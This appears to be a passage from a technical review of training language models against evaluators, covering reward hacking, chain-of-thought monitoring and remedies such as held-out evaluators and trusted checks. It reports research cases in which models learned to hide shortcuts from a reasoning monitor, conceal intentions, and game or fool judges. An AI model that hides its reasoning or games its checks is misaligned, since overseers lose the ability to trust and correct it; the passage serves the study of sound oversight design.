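Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. The run did not feed into any product. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

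If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions give a fair count, the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention them less often. The shortcuts were ways of cheating at tasks rather than false statements, but an evaluator that relies on the model to admit when it is guessing would lose its evidence in the same way.

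Light training on such a signal can still help. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that rewarding agents based on a monitor of their reasoning made them more capable and better behaved when the optimization was weak, but that they learned to hide their intentions when it was stronger. Nobody has a general rule for how much optimization is too much, so a builder who wants to use written reasoning as evidence for a veto should probably keep it out of the reward.

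### Where training on verdicts worked

The clearest success for a truth evaluator comes from mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to false statements, each made by removing one condition from a true theorem. Each statement had its own short program, which checked that a proposed counterexample met the remaining conditions and broke the conclusion. A model with four billion parameters improved from 30% to 50% on 201 new problems, where six commercial models scored between 42% and 58%.

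One of the researchers then checked 177 verdicts by hand. Of the 101 counterexamples that the programs had accepted, 99 were valid, and the audit found no sign that the generator had learned to game the programs. This is encouraging because another language model had written the programs, and such programs often contain mistaken assumptions. With only 101 accepted examples, the true share of invalid ones could be as high as about 7%, but widespread gaming would have been hard to miss. The generator also had few ways to game the programs, because it submitted a single mathematical object and they ignored everything else it wrote.

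Other evaluators with known faults did not always do measurable harm. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. Training on them inflated the score by 8.4 points and left accuracy on separate tests almost unchanged. Even after 800 steps, the generator did not produce more wrong programs that passed the tests. In another study, a checking tool helped although only 25–39% of the answers it approved were right. It helped when its verdicts gave some answers extra weight in a vote, but using them to discard answers made the results worse.

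A judge's overall accuracy is at best a rough guide to whether training on its verdicts will improve the generator. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved the generator, while those right 81% of the time or less made it worse than before training. If half of the answers in that test were right, an accuracy of 81% corresponds to a J of 0.62. If the judges' mistakes had been random, the generator should have learned at 62% of full speed. It got worse instead, which suggests that the mistakes were not random.

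A better benchmark score also doesn't prove that the evaluator is good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained on random rewards, compared with 29.1 when trained on correct ones. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped, but one possible explanation is that the model had already seen many of the problems. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model.

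### Remedies and their tested limits

The simplest precaution is to keep one evaluator out of training. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi makes it an absolute rule never to train on the signal used to detect misbehavior. Other remedies try to repair the training itself. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes directing whatever the model learns from attempts flagged as cheating into a separate set of weights, rather than penalizing those attempts. The developer deletes these weights after training.

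| Remedy | Result in tests | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one evaluator out of training | Exposed a gap of about 30 points that the training score had hidden | Detects the problem but doesn't prevent it |
| Use a trusted evaluator at every tenth step | Turned plateaus into delays | Did not stop a collapse |
| Use a trusted evaluator at every second step | Prevented collapse | The cheaper evaluator still ended up accepting nearly everything |
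| Retrain the evaluator on its known weaknesses | Cut false acceptances per run from 655 to 42 on average and prevented all eight collapses | A new search found weaknesses that succeeded 9–31% of the time |
| Delete what the model learned from flagged cheating | Prevented cheating, including some that the monitors missed | Tested only on small models with simple monitors |

The 30-point gap comes from an experiment by Zouak and colleagues, who trained two versions of their generator. One earned a reward only for a complete counterexample, while the other also got partial credit. Both found counterexamples to half of the new false statements, so a builder who looked only at the training task would have had no reason to prefer either. The researchers then gave both versions 347 true theorems, which neither had trained on, and asked whether each was true. The version trained with partial credit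 recognized 34% of them as true, and the version trained without it recognized 65%.

Trusted checks are a lot of work if people have to make them. The arithmetic experiments produced 256 answers per step, so checking every tenth of the 500 steps takes 12,800 trusted verdicts, and checking every second step takes 64,000. Trusted checks can also make the generator accurate again while leaving the untrusted evaluator unable to serve as a veto. In most of the runs by Egashira and colleagues, the generator learned both to do the sums correctly and to include a feature that the untrusted evaluator always accepted, so that evaluator could no longer tell the generator's right answers from its wrong ones.

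A builder with two evaluators should therefore usually train on one and keep the other for the veto. The generator that learned to name a source every time gives 60 right and 40 wrong answers per hundred, and the evaluator it trained on releases all 40 wrong ones. Suppose a second evaluator, kept out of training, looks up each date in an official register and accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It would release 54 right answers and 2 wrong ones.

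Those numbers depend on the assumption that training hasn't changed the second evaluator's error rates, which is plausible for a register but less so for another language model. Gupta and Joshi describe generators that were trained against reasoning models as judges and then fooled the stronger judge that the researchers had reserved for grading. A held-out evaluator also loses some independence each time the builder consults it. If the builder trains 20 versions of a generator and releases the one the held-out evaluator scores highest, that is a mild form of training on its verdicts, and the winner's score will be a little too high. Labeling a fresh sample of the chosen version's answers gives a fairer estimate, as long as the builder doesn't then use those labels to choose again.
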